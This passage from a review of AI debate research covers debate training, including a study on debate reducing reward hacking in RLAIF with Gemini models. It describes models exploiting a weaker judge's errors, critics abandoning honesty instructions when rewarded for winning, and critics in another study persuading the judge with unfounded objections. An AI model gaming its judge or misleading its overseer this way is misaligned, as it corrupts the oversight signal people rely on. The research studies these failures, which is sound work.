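Even successful judges may have mostly trusted the critic, since their scores ended up within three points of the critic's own. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong, although the critic's mistakes probably fell on harder problems. The commenter on the update compared this procedure to a grader with extra help, which seems fair because the critic was free to agree and had no reason to mislead anyone. The experiment shows that a weak judge can benefit from a better one, but it provides little evidence about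 whether the judge could resist a critic that was trying to win.

### Training models to win debates

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method in which the judge's verdicts reward the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this on the QuALITY stories in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. After they trained models to win, a judge who could not see the text became more accurate. However, they assigned the debaters the answers to defend, so the experiment does not show whether such training leads a model to give better answers of its own.

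Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate training on mathematics problems similar to those in an American school competition. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's verdicts serve as another's reward. Debaters can hack this reward by learning to exploit the judge's errors, so that their rewards rise while their answers get worse.

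The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which they never updated. They trained the stronger model under three reward schemes:

- **Judge alone:** the model solves a problem, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- **Debate:** the same model also plays a critic, which writes a short objection before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. If six votes accept the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
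- **Answer key:** the model earns a reward only if its final answer is correct. This shows roughly how much it could improve with perfect judgement.

Accuracy on problems not used in training peaked at 72.6% for models supervised by the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between an unaided judge and a perfect one. The model learned to outperform the judge that supervised it, which could solve only 66.7% of the problems.

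A two-point difference is small, and this one comes from three training runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the answer key. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they acknowledge that this is an overestimate because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

With the judge alone, accuracy declined after its peak as training continued, while with debate it stayed near its highest level. This difference matters more than the peak itself because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't know when to stop. The researchers also measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using a statistic on which a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores zero. The score fell steadily with the judge alone but held up much longer with debate.

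Replies were more useful in the work of Kenton and colleagues than in that of Elasky and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. With this judge, one critique helped, and letting the solver answer the critique helped more. The weakened judge with a reply produced a solver nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge produced without a reply. Adding a reply did not help the normal judge.

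Training also largely overrode the instructions the researchers had given the models. In one test, they told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but after training it reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver without that instruction. They also told some critics to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. These critics often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because they received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. Cicero's workers had no such reason to keep arguing, so participants who are sincere in a peer discussion may become less so once a system rewards winning.

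The researchers then rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, and the critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. A critic may therefore recognise an error and still be unable to convince the judge. Persuading the judge was harder because a solution counted as right if its final answer was right. Even after the critic exposed a faulty step, the judge might have had to work out alone whether the answer was wrong.

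In early runs of debate training without a word limit, the critic came to win almost every debate, so the researchers limited critiques to 50–150 words. The limit kept the two sides balanced but could also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Debate training was also slower, partly because only half of each batch of examples taught the model to solve problems.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues with a less encouraging result. That experiment also trained models by having them debate mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with unfounded objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The models could already solve and judge most of them, so Wells and colleagues limited how long the models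 could reason, which may have changed what the models learned.

It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic was no better than no critic. They also describe an experiment by Gould and colleagues that imitated training by generating several arguments and keeping the most successful. There, adding a critic raised accuracy, but improving the critic added little. If a fixed critic is enough, developers could avoid much of the cost and instability of training two opponents together.
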